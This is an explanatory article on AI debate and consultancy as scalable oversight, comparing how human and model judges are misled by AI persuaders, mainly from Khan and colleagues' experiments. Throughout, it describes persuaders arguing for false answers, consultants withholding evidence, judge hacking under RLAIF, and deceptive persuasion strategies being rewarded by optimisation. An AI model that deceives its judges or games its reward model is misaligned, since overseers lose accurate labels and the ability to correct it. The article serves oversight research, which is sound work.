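# Human and AI judges compared when AI systems argue to persuade them

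## What is being compared, and how can one tell that a judge has been misled?

In research on the oversight of AI systems, a judge is a person or language model that reads arguments written by an AI system, called the persuader, and picks the answer it finds more believable. Developers already use both human and model judges to grade what AI systems produce. Since 2024, several research groups have shown AI-written arguments to both kinds of judge and counted how often each accepts a false answer. A developer who fears that fluent but wrong answers fool human raters could use these counts to decide whether to have a model do the rating instead, since the switch protects training only if the model is harder to fool.

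### Why a judge may know less than the system it judges

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Such a system can have two kinds of advantage over a judge. An information gap exists when the persuader has read something the judge has not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) created one by letting debaters, but not judges, read science-fiction stories about 27,700 characters long. A capability gap exists when both see the same material but the persuader understands it better, as when a novice at the board game Go looks at a champion program's move. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) created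 capability gaps by having weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, logic and science questions.

An experimenter can close an information gap at any time by giving the judge the text, but nobody can close a capability gap this way, so results from one setting do not automatically apply to the other.

The judge's verdict matters most when it is used to train the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The system then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true from false, the system learns to sound truthful without being truthful. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human raters with a language model and uses its verdicts as the reward. *Debate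 Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system under training can then learn to exploit its judge's consistent errors, a failure known as judge hacking.

### Debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both agents are trained to win. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where the claim holds.

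Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human judge needs to follow just one line of objections until an agent has no reply left, rather than survey every destination. They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge with limited computing time can handle the class of problems called NP by checking single answers, and PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger, by watching perfectly played debates.

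"AI Safety via Debate" reported one small experiment. Two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, one defending the true digit and the other a false one. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen by the agents, and 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. Because the classifier saw only pixels, the result left open whether the paper's claim holds for judges who can be swayed by wording.

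Most later experiments assign the answers, so that one debater always defends the truth and the other a falsehood. In an invented example, the judge must decide why a lighthouse keeper in a short story puts out her lamp one night. The true answer is that she wants to keep a smuggler's boat from finding the harbour, and the false one is that she has run out of oil. The debaters, two copies of the same model, have read the story, but the judge has not.

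In the first round, both copies write at the same time, without seeing each other's text. The debater for the false answer quotes a line about an oil drum that rang hollow. The debater for the true answer quotes the passage in which the keeper recognises the boat. In the second round, the honest debater points out that the hollow drum belongs to an earlier winter and quotes a later delivery of oil. Its opponent replies that recognising a boat does not prove a motive. The judge chooses an answer after a third round.

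Consultancy uses the same question but only one persuader, the consultant, who is assigned one of the two answers by coin toss. If the consultant gets the false answer, it quotes the hollow drum, and no opponent will mention the delivery. The judge may ask questions but has to think to ask about the delivery, and the consultant can answer evasively. The judge knows that consultants are wrong half the time but not whether this one is. A judge who always believed the consultant, or never did, would score 50%.

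Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a worst case of human feedback, in which one rater faces one better-informed system that may be arguing for a falsehood. They acknowledge that a real assistant may be right more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore call consultancy a weak baseline. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, it may be because consultancy made them less accurate. Only a comparison with judges who heard no arguments can show whether it did.

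### Persuasiveness

Persuasiveness is how often judges pick the answer a persuader defends, whether or not that answer is true. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with human and AI judges, measures it as a win rate. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping answers the second time, and the win rate averages the two results.

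To rank many persuaders on one scale they convert win rates into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The ratings are numbers chosen so that the difference between any two persuaders predicts the result when they meet:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

If a persuader is rated 200 points above its opponent, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316. The expected win rate is then 1/1.316, or about 76%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. The expected win rate depends only on the difference between ratings, so experimenters can set any one persuader's rating to zero.

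None of this requires knowing the right answers. When the experimenters do know them, they can give each persuader two ratings, one for debates in which it defends the truth and one for debates in which it defends a falsehood. If a model's rating is 200 points higher when it defends the truth, the truth should win about 76% of debates between two copies of that model, and this percentage is the judge's accuracy. If both ratings rise by 100 points, the model has become more persuasive but the judge's accuracy stays the same, because it depends only on the gap between the two ratings.

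An experiment can also be designed to separate persuasion from truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) took debates about detective stories and added rhetorical devices, such as needless jargon, to one side. Because that side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others, a general shift in verdicts towards it is evidence of persuasion alone.

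### Four measures of how far arguments mislead a judge

Final accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right after reading the arguments. The gain is final accuracy minus the unaided baseline, meaning the judge's accuracy on the same kind of question with no arguments. Reversals are changes of mind: a harmful reversal goes from a right answer to a wrong one, a beneficial reversal from wrong to right. Performance gap recovered compares the gain with the largest gain one could expect:

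performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − unaided baseline) / (accuracy with full information − unaided baseline)

Here the protocol is debate or consultancy, and full information usually means the judge reads the source text. The invented figures below are for a person and a model each answering the same 100 questions.

| | Human judge | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the arguments | 50 | 80 |
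| Right after the arguments (final accuracy) | 70 | 84 |
| Gain | 20 | 4 |
| Harmful reversals | 5 of 50 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Beneficial reversals | 25 of 50 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Right with full information | 90 | 86 |
| Performance gap recovered | 50% | 67% |

Which judge is more easily misled depends on the measure. The model ends more accurate and recovers a larger share of its gap, but the person's accuracy improves five times as much, and the person gives up fewer right answers in response to false arguments.

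In real results too, the judge that improves more can still end up less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.4%. People gained about 16 points and the model under 6, but the model was still far more accurate after debate. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because the researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the topic but planted no belief in GPT-5.2's instructions in this test.

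The choice of measure should depend on the purpose. Final accuracy matters to a developer who needs correct training labels, because a wrong label does the same damage whatever the judge thought beforehand. The gain shows whether the arguments helped overall. Harmful reversals are closest to the everyday sense of "misled", because they count only the cases in which a judge switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The gain can be small even when there are many harmful reversals. The invented model's gain of 4 points, for example, is 16 beneficial reversals minus 12 harmful ones.

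Percentages of reversals need careful reading because researchers divide by different totals. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that one group of human judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of all debate sessions. Those judges had started out right in 64.2% of sessions, so they switched to a wrong answer in about 13% of the sessions where they could have done so.

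Performance gap recovered accounts for how little a judge who starts at 80% can improve, but it becomes unstable when the gap is narrow. One more right answer would raise it from 67% to 83% for the invented model, but only from 50% to 52.5% for the person. Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) for strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. Some authors still apply it to the model being trained rather than to the judge. The 45% that Kenton and colleagues report in their 2026 study is one such figure, so it cannot be compared with a judge's score.

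### What a fair comparison requires

Vision scientists faced a similar difficulty when they compared people with image-recognition networks. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* warns that such comparisons mean little if the people and the networks take different tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI systems. This reasoning implies four conditions for comparing human and AI judges of AI arguments.

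Both kinds of judge should read the same transcripts. If judges can question the persuaders, each session produces a different transcript, so a person and a model no longer assess the same arguments. Fixed transcripts avoid this, though small differences remain. Khan and colleagues had their model judges assess each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped, to offset the models' preference for one position in the order. This method does not suit human judges, because they would already know the arguments on the second reading.

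Human and AI judges should also get the same questions, since a judge who gets easier ones will look harder to fool. Human time is expensive, so researchers are tempted to test models on many more questions than people. Khan and colleagues tested people on 47 questions and model judges on those 47 plus a separate set of 400, so a direct comparison has to use only the 47.

Human and AI judges also each need their own two baselines, one unaided and one with full information. The unaided baseline can show that a model's training included the source text, so it can answer without any arguments. Researchers obtain this baseline either from a separate test, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2024, or by asking each judge for an answer before the arguments begin, as Rahman and colleagues did. Only the second method shows whether a judge changed its answer after the arguments. Full-information baselines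 for people are rarer. Khan and colleagues used a figure of 89% from the creators of their question set instead of running their own. When a task has no hidden text to give the judge, performance gap recovered needs a different ceiling.

Finally, the persuader should not have been tuned to only one kind of judge. A common way to strengthen a persuader is best-of-N, in which it writes N arguments and a scoring model picks the one it rates most convincing. This favours arguments that persuade the scoring model, which may not be the ones that persuade people. Liu and colleagues went further by testing each embellished debate on six language models and keeping it only if at least one model moved towards the embellished side and none moved away. They then had 369 people judge one debate each. Because the debates were selected for their effect on models, the experiment can show that the embellishments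 sway people, but not whether people are more or less easily swayed than models.

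## Who judged better when people and models read the same arguments?

Khan and colleagues ran the first large experiment in which people and language models judged the same AI persuaders on the same questions. People were more accurate than the models after debate, after consultancy and with no arguments at all. The experiment took place in the winter of 2023–24, and its strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, is now several generations old, so today's models might score quite differently. But Khan and colleagues also tested both kinds of judge without arguments, so we can ask whether people handled the arguments better or were simply more accurate to begin with.

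### Earlier experiments with human judges

Overlapping teams centred on New York University ran three earlier experiments with only human judges, and debate had mixed results. All three experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid freelance writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and to back each argument with up to three quotes. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with the whole story on screen. In the largest group of questions, the crowdworkers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the quotes, and 71.7% with the story, the quotes and the arguments. The quotes seemed to help, but the arguments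 added nothing. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignore them.

Those writers never replied to each other. Later that year Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a written rebuttal to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges picked the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotes, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

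Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges, who had to depend on the debaters but could ask questions and decide when to stop. The 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The evidence for a real difference is fairly weak (p = 0.04), and the conditions were not perfectly matched because the team added consultancy only partway through data collection.

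When GPT-4 did the arguing instead of people, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges scoring 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also repeated itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared. Experimenters needed a more persuasive model to test whether debate protects a judge from a persuasive AI system.

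### How Khan and colleagues set up the comparison

Khan and colleagues also used QuALITY and hid the story. They kept only questions that all readers with unlimited time had answered correctly but fewer than half of those with 45 seconds had. Each question had two options, the right answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most tempting.

The main persuaders were copies of GPT-4-Turbo strengthened by best-of-16, in which another copy that had not seen the story chose among 16 arguments. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per turn and each consultant up to 300, so the judge received at most 900 words from the persuaders in either protocol.

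A program checked every quote against the story and marked it as verified if the words matched exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation. People saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow, and the models saw equivalent labels. Without this tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was true, and the judge couldn't find out. The results therefore apply to arguments that rest on checkable evidence.

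The four model judges were GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the four. Khan and colleagues also hired 30 fluent English speakers as judges, at $35 an hour. The recruits spent a week on easier questions, seeing the right answer after each one, and a second week on hard questions without seeing the answers. The researchers then dropped those who agreed least with the other judges or wrote poor explanations. The remaining 21 gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the final test.

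Both protocols had a static and an interactive version. In the static version, the person read a finished transcript, and in consultancies GPT-4-Turbo had already put the judge's questions to the consultant. In the interactive version, the person asked the questions. The software generated a new transcript for each person, so two people with the same question and protocol read different wording. The debate and consultancy figures below compare people and models on the same 47 questions, but both human baselines, unaided and with the full story, come from other questions. To compare confidence, Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts that people had read.

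### People scored higher, but debate helped both equally

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments (unaided baseline) | 60% | 48% |
| After consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| After debate | 88% | 76% |
| With the full story | 89% (assumed) | 92.5% |
| Gain from consultancy | 18 points | 6 points |
| Gain from debate | 28 points | 28 points |
| Performance gap recovered, consultancy | 62% | 13% |
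| Performance gap recovered, debate | 97% | 63% |

People were 12 percentage points more accurate than models, both after debate and with no arguments. Their lead doubled under consultancy, where the judge hears from a single advocate. Models scored 54% in that setting, barely better than chance, while people were right more than three-quarters of the time.

Some of these differences are better supported than others. With only 47 questions, a score of 76% has a standard error of about 6 points, so another 47 questions of the same kind could easily have produced a score 6 points higher or lower. The human lead of 12 points after debate is about twice the standard error, and the lead of 24 points after consultancy is about four times. People also judged better after debate than after consultancy, and this difference is well supported. It was statistically significant in both the static and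 the interactive version, and it appeared in every practice batch that included both protocols. Rahman and colleagues later found the same advantage for debate when people judged claims about COVID-19.

People judged debates just as accurately whether or not they could question the debaters. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because judges can use questions to steer debaters towards whatever is still unclear. In a larger test on 400 questions, model judges were less accurate when they questioned the debaters.

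People's advantage over models is larger when measured by performance gap recovered than by raw gain, but the 97% figure for people depends on an assumed ceiling of 89%. That ceiling comes from QuALITY's own annotators, who worked on a broader set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues expected people with the story to do better than that on their stricter selection. Michael and colleagues, who filtered their questions in a similar way, estimated a ceiling of 92.5%, which would lower the human figure to 86%. Even a ceiling of 100% would leave people at 70%, above the models' 63%. Khan and colleagues calculated a similar figure for model judges, 60%, on the 400 questions.

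The human baseline is a bigger uncertainty. People cannot judge a question fairly once they have seen arguments about it, so Khan and colleagues measured unaided accuracy on 24 other questions, which may have been easier or harder to guess than the 47 in the test. If people would have scored 50% unaided on the test questions, debate improved their accuracy by 38 points, much more than it improved the models'. If they would have scored 65%, the gain was 23 points, which is less than the models gained.

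The 60% figure may be too high. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they felt they were guessing. But people can guess better than chance without knowing it, for instance because one answer sounds more like something that would happen in a story. The equal gains of 28 points are best read as a rough tie.

### Why people chose wrong answers

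People were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read all 161 of these cases, along with the judges' written explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and labelled what had gone wrong. A case could have several labels.

In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In one story, nobody in town has heard of a man called Haron Gorka. The right answer is that he is a visitor from another star system, but the consultant argued that he was using a false name. It quoted a post office worker and the police, who did not know him, and left out a line in which the visitors mention travelling between stars for centuries. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, and the consultant replied that the townspeople's ignorance pointed to a false name. After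 another question, the judge gave up and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

The judge in this case asked a sensible question but still reached the wrong answer. When a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Only 14% of consultancy errors involved a judge siding with a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

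When judges got a debate wrong, the honest debater was usually at fault. In 67% of the errors it had chosen poor quotes, and in 26% it had not properly answered its opponent. One debate was about a conversation in which two aliens explain what they are doing on Earth. Paul is looking for a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The dishonest debater attributed the narrator's line to Paul. A slightly longer quotation would have settled the matter by showing who was speaking, but the honest debater repeated the same unattributed line in all three rounds. The judge sided with the dishonest debater, again at 55%.

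Michael and colleagues had found a similar pattern with human persuaders. In 52% of consultancy errors, the judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and in 46% of debate errors, the honest debater had made poor use of the evidence. Another 25% of debate errors came from judges who stopped after one round, before anyone could expose a lie. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three partly to prevent this.

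These causes suggest different remedies. A better honest debater would remove many of the debate errors, although its opponent would presumably improve too. In consultancy, a more skilful persuader would only be better at hiding the evidence.

Khan and colleagues did not label the model judges' errors in the same way, so it is unclear whether models failed for the same reasons. There are some hints that the models deferred too readily. They sometimes believed quotes marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Their accuracy in consultancy also rose with more rounds, and Khan and colleagues suspect that repeated questioning made them less inclined to agree with the consultant. In debate, extra rounds did not help GPT-4-Turbo and made weaker judges less accurate.

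### How much of the gain came from the quotes?

A judge who reads a debate sees verified quotes from the story, while a judge with no arguments sees only the question and the two answers. The 28-point gain therefore combines the effects of new information and of the arguing, and a few well-chosen quotes alone might have produced some of it.

Khan and colleagues varied whether persuaders could argue, quote, or do both, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with both, and most accurate with quotes alone. The dishonest side could use arguments to explain away the evidence. People may also judge better from quotes alone. In a survey, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. Crowdworkers in the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues had also done best with quotes and no arguments.

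This helps to explain why the single-turn and two-turn experiments found no benefit from debate. Their judges already had quotes and some time with the story, so debate could only help by improving on a baseline of around 75%. Khan and colleagues' judges started with almost no information. A developer who can show raters the source material would probably gain much less than 28 points by adding a debate.

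Hearing both sides may explain much of debate's advantage over consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer. On harder questions, a model judge was 56.7% accurate with a single consultant, 62.0% with double consultancy and 65.7% with debate. On easier questions, accuracy was nearly the same with double consultancy (82.2%) and debate (82.5%).

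### People were too cautious and the model too sure

A judge's confidence matters because a developer can discard low-confidence verdicts and keep the rest. This works only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

After debates, the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right more often than their stated confidence implied. In static debates, keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. The judges were less well calibrated after consultancies, and debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy at every confidence threshold the researchers set.

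GPT-4-Turbo, judging the same transcripts, was over-confident with every protocol. It sometimes gave a verdict with more than 98% confidence, then reversed it when the two answers swapped places. In consultancy, its accuracy remained low even on the verdicts it was most confident about. A developer who relied on such a model to flag its doubtful verdicts would miss many of the wrong ones.

However, the conditions favoured people. They had spent one to two hours on a calibration game before the test, and the form capped their confidence at 95%. They also had to write an explanation for each verdict. Khan and colleagues took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B, without asking it to reason first. A model that reasoned before stating its confidence might have done better or worse.

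People without that training can be over-confident too. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Judges' average calibration error was still lower after human debates (11 percentage points) than after human consultancies (17 points).

### Practised judges and model-tuned arguments

The 21 people who judged Khan and colleagues' final test were not typical raters. The researchers had selected them for agreement with their peers, which turned out to correlate closely with accuracy. The judges had also given 2,362 verdicts in earlier trial runs, an average of about 112 each. They received no feedback on those verdicts but had plenty of time to learn how the persuaders behaved. Crowdworkers who label data for a few minutes at a time might do considerably worse.

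The models had no such practice. Khan and colleagues refined the instructions for the model judges but showed them no worked examples in the main comparison. In a separate test, showing GPT-4-Turbo up to four past debates with the right answers raised its accuracy by about 6 points, half the human lead after debate. Taking a majority of several verdicts also improved results for both people and models.

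The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo to choose the arguments, which also complicates the comparison. This fitted the persuaders to the model's preferences, and there is evidence that people's preferences differ. Khan and colleagues had people judge two weaker persuaders, one based on Claude 2.1 and one on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Model judges had rated the Claude persuader 139 Elo points higher, enough to win about 69% of debates between the two, but human judges were about equally accurate with either.

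Tuning the arguments to the model judge probably helped it in debates and hurt it in consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates less accurately when a different model, GPT-4-Base, picked the debaters' arguments. In consultancy, stronger selection made GPT-4-Turbo less accurate, because consultants with the wrong answer gained more from it than those with the right one. People's 24-point lead may be partly due to their facing consultants tuned to persuade a model. Khan and colleagues did not test consultants whose arguments people had selected.

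## Do judges become more or less accurate as persuaders improve?

In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges faced persuaders of a single skill level. AI systems keep improving, so a developer also needs to know whether judges will do better or worse against stronger persuaders. To find out, the researchers built 20 debaters and a set of consultants, with varying levels of skill. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. People judged only a few of these persuaders, so the evidence about human judges is much more limited.

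### A tournament of 20 debaters

The debaters were seven versions each of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. In the plain version, the model wrote one argument per turn. In the best-of-N versions, it wrote N candidate arguments per turn, with N as high as 32, and GPT-4-Turbo scored them. GPT-4-Turbo was given each candidate alongside a stock reply in which the opponent merely insisted on being right, and it estimated how likely the candidate's side was to be correct. The candidate with the highest estimate went into the debate.

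Other versions used critique-and-refinement. A critic that had read the story wrote up to 16 short critiques of the debater's draft, the scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote its argument. Some versions used both methods. Khan and colleagues also required every argument to be 70 to 150 words long. GPT-4-Turbo tended to favour longer arguments, so without these limits a debater could have risen in the ranking just by writing more.

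The tournament had four rounds. In each round, debaters with similar records met, and no pair met twice. Each of the 40 matches covered 291 questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo later judged the same transcripts. Three of the matches give an idea of the differences in skill:

| Match | Judge: GPT-4-Turbo | Judge: Claude 2.1 | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
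| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-32 against GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-8 | 81.9% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-16 against plain GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-16 against GPT-4-Turbo best-of-8 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 51.1% |

The percentages are win rates for the debater named first. A debater's rating depended most on its underlying model. Best-of-N helped more than critique-and-refinement, but its benefit levelled off at about 16 arguments for GPT-4-Turbo.

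### Accuracy depends on the gap between two ratings

A high rating shows that a debater wins often, but not whether it wins more often when defending the right answer. Khan and colleagues therefore rated each debater separately on defending the right answer (its true-side rating) and the wrong one (its false-side rating).

When a debater meets a copy of itself, which researchers call self-play, the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between these two ratings:

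accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where gap = true-side rating − false-side rating

Suppose a debater has a true-side rating of 50 and a false-side rating of −50, so that its judge is right 64% of the time. The researchers then optimise it to win. The invented figures below show three possible results:

| Points added to the true side | Points added to the false side | New gap | Judge accuracy |
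|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 64% |
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 76% |
| 50 | 150 | 0 | 50% |

The debater gains an average of 100 points in each of the three cases, but the judge's accuracy can stay the same, rise or fall. Accuracy rises only if optimisation helps the true side more than the false side.

Debaters in the tournament were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge rose strongly with the debater's overall rating, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the same upward trend as judges.

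If judges reliably become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive, developers could get more accurate verdicts by training debaters only to win, even if the developers don't know any of the right answers.

### Do other experiments find the same trend?

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also used QuALITY questions and model judges, but it improved the debaters' instructions instead of selecting among arguments. The researchers started with 35 short instructions in seven styles, including logic, flattery and lying. In each of 20 generations, copies of one model debated one another, each following a different instruction. The researchers then dropped the lower-rated half of the instructions in each style and had a model write variations on the rest.

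With a small model of 7 billion parameters, debaters with higher ratings also led the judge to more correct answers on new questions (a correlation of 0.89). That run used only ten questions. The correlation also includes deliberately inept debaters that the researchers kept for comparison, and these may account for much of it.

In another run, logical strategies had the highest ratings for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception. If deceptive strategies kept gaining, accuracy might fall again in a longer run.

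In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that judges were about as accurate with stronger debaters as with weaker ones. They rated judges by how often the judges reached the right answer, and debaters by how often the judge failed to. More capable models rated higher as judges but about the same as debaters. The gap formula predicts the debater result if both sides of a debate improve equally.

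Engels and colleagues report a similar pattern on QuALITY, so the difference from the tournament doesn't come only from the choice of questions. They used a public chatbot ranking to measure models' general capability, whereas Khan and colleagues ranked debaters by how often they won. A more capable model is not necessarily a more persuasive debater.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues raised a debater's rating with best-of-4 sampling, but judges did not become significantly more accurate. On questions without a hidden text, the gap did not clearly widen.

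### Verified quotes gave the true side an advantage

The tournament result fits the claim by Irving and colleagues that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. But in this experiment, a program checked every quote against the story, which made it harder for the persuaders to lie.

Stronger debaters made more use of the quote verification system. GPT-4-Turbo relied mostly on verified quotes, while weaker models more often invented quotes or repeated old ones. Best-of-N and critique-and-refinement increased the number of verified quotes. A story usually contains more good evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one, so a debater that gets better at finding real quotes should gain more when it defends the right answer.

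The scores given during the debates support the same conclusion. With each round, the scoring model, GPT-4-Turbo, scored arguments for the right answer higher and arguments for the wrong one lower. This suggests that false claims became harder to defend once an opponent had replied to them.

GPT-4-Turbo was a less accurate judge when persuaders could argue but not quote, in both consultancies and debates. Khan and colleagues ran this test only with their best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo persuaders. It therefore shows that quotes help a judge who faces a strong persuader, but not whether accuracy would still rise with persuasiveness if persuaders couldn't quote.

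The judge also has to pay attention to the labels. In a test on 150 questions, Khan and colleagues relabeled one side's verified quotes as unverified in finished debates. Under their early instructions, the model judge was about equally accurate whichever side they relabeled, so it was ignoring the labels. After they rewrote the instructions to stress verification, the judge's accuracy was high when the false side's quotes were labeled unverified and low when the true side's were. A developer who copied the debate format without such instructions could lose much of the protection that the quotes provide.

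### Better consultants made model judges less accurate

Khan and colleagues applied the same two methods, best-of-N and critique-and-refinement, to the consultants, again with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was less accurate with consultants whose answers it accepted more often.

Consultancy needs a different calculation, because the consultant has no opponent. Let *t* be the share of cases in which the judge accepts a consultant who defends the right answer, and *f* the share in which the judge accepts one who defends the wrong answer. Half the consultants defend each answer, so:

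persuasiveness = (t + f) / 2

accuracy = (t + (1 − f)) / 2

In an invented example, the judge accepts 85% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. The consultant's persuasiveness is 70% and the judge's accuracy is 65%. After optimisation, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Persuasiveness rises to 85%, but accuracy falls to 55%, because the acceptance rate rises by only 5 points for right answers and by 25 for wrong ones.

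In the main experiment, model judges were 54% accurate when GPT-4-Turbo was the persuader, so they accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Human judges were 78% accurate and accepted right answers 56 points more often than wrong ones.

A very persuasive consultant inevitably lowers judges' accuracy. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and judges accept 90% of the answers they hear, they must accept at least 80% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy can't exceed 60%. Debate has no such limit, because judges always reject one of the two debaters, however persuasive both are.

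This limit doesn't explain why accuracy fell over the whole range, including among consultants that often failed to persuade the judge. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models began as good advocates of right answers and poor advocates of wrong ones. Developers had trained them on human feedback, which tends to reward honesty, and a consultant assigned a wrong answer would often concede that it was wrong, even when instructed not to. Optimisation could do little to improve the arguments for right answers, but it could remove the concessions from the case for wrong ones and find more deceptive arguments.

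If this explanation is right, judges of the unoptimised consultants benefited because those consultants argued poorly for falsehoods. A model that argued well for falsehoods from the start would mislead judges without any optimisation. Accuracy might then decline less with optimisation, because the false side would have less room to improve, but judges would be no safer from being misled.

The same models had the same weakness in debates, yet there the true side gained more, most likely because debaters face an opponent. Nobody corrects a consultant who presents the evidence misleadingly, but in a debate the other side can quote the passage that the misleading argument leaves out, and optimisation makes that side better at doing so. Khan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. One way to test it would be double consultancy, in which both sides present evidence but neither can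 reply.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a similar contrast with reinforcement learning. Training debaters to win raised a model judge's accuracy, but training consultants to persuade did not.

### When a different model picks the arguments

In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both picked the arguments and judged the debates. When Khan and colleagues instead used GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained as an assistant, to pick the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately. The link between its accuracy and the debaters' ratings was also weaker.

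This test has two weaknesses. Khan and colleagues reused the ratings from the original tournament, but a debater may be more or less persuasive when a different model picks its arguments. GPT-4-Base also strongly favoured answers listed in one position, so it may have been bad at recognising a good argument.

There is better evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the judge being the same model that scored the arguments. GPT-4-Turbo picked the arguments used in the tournament debaters' transcripts, but Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged more accurately as the debaters improved.

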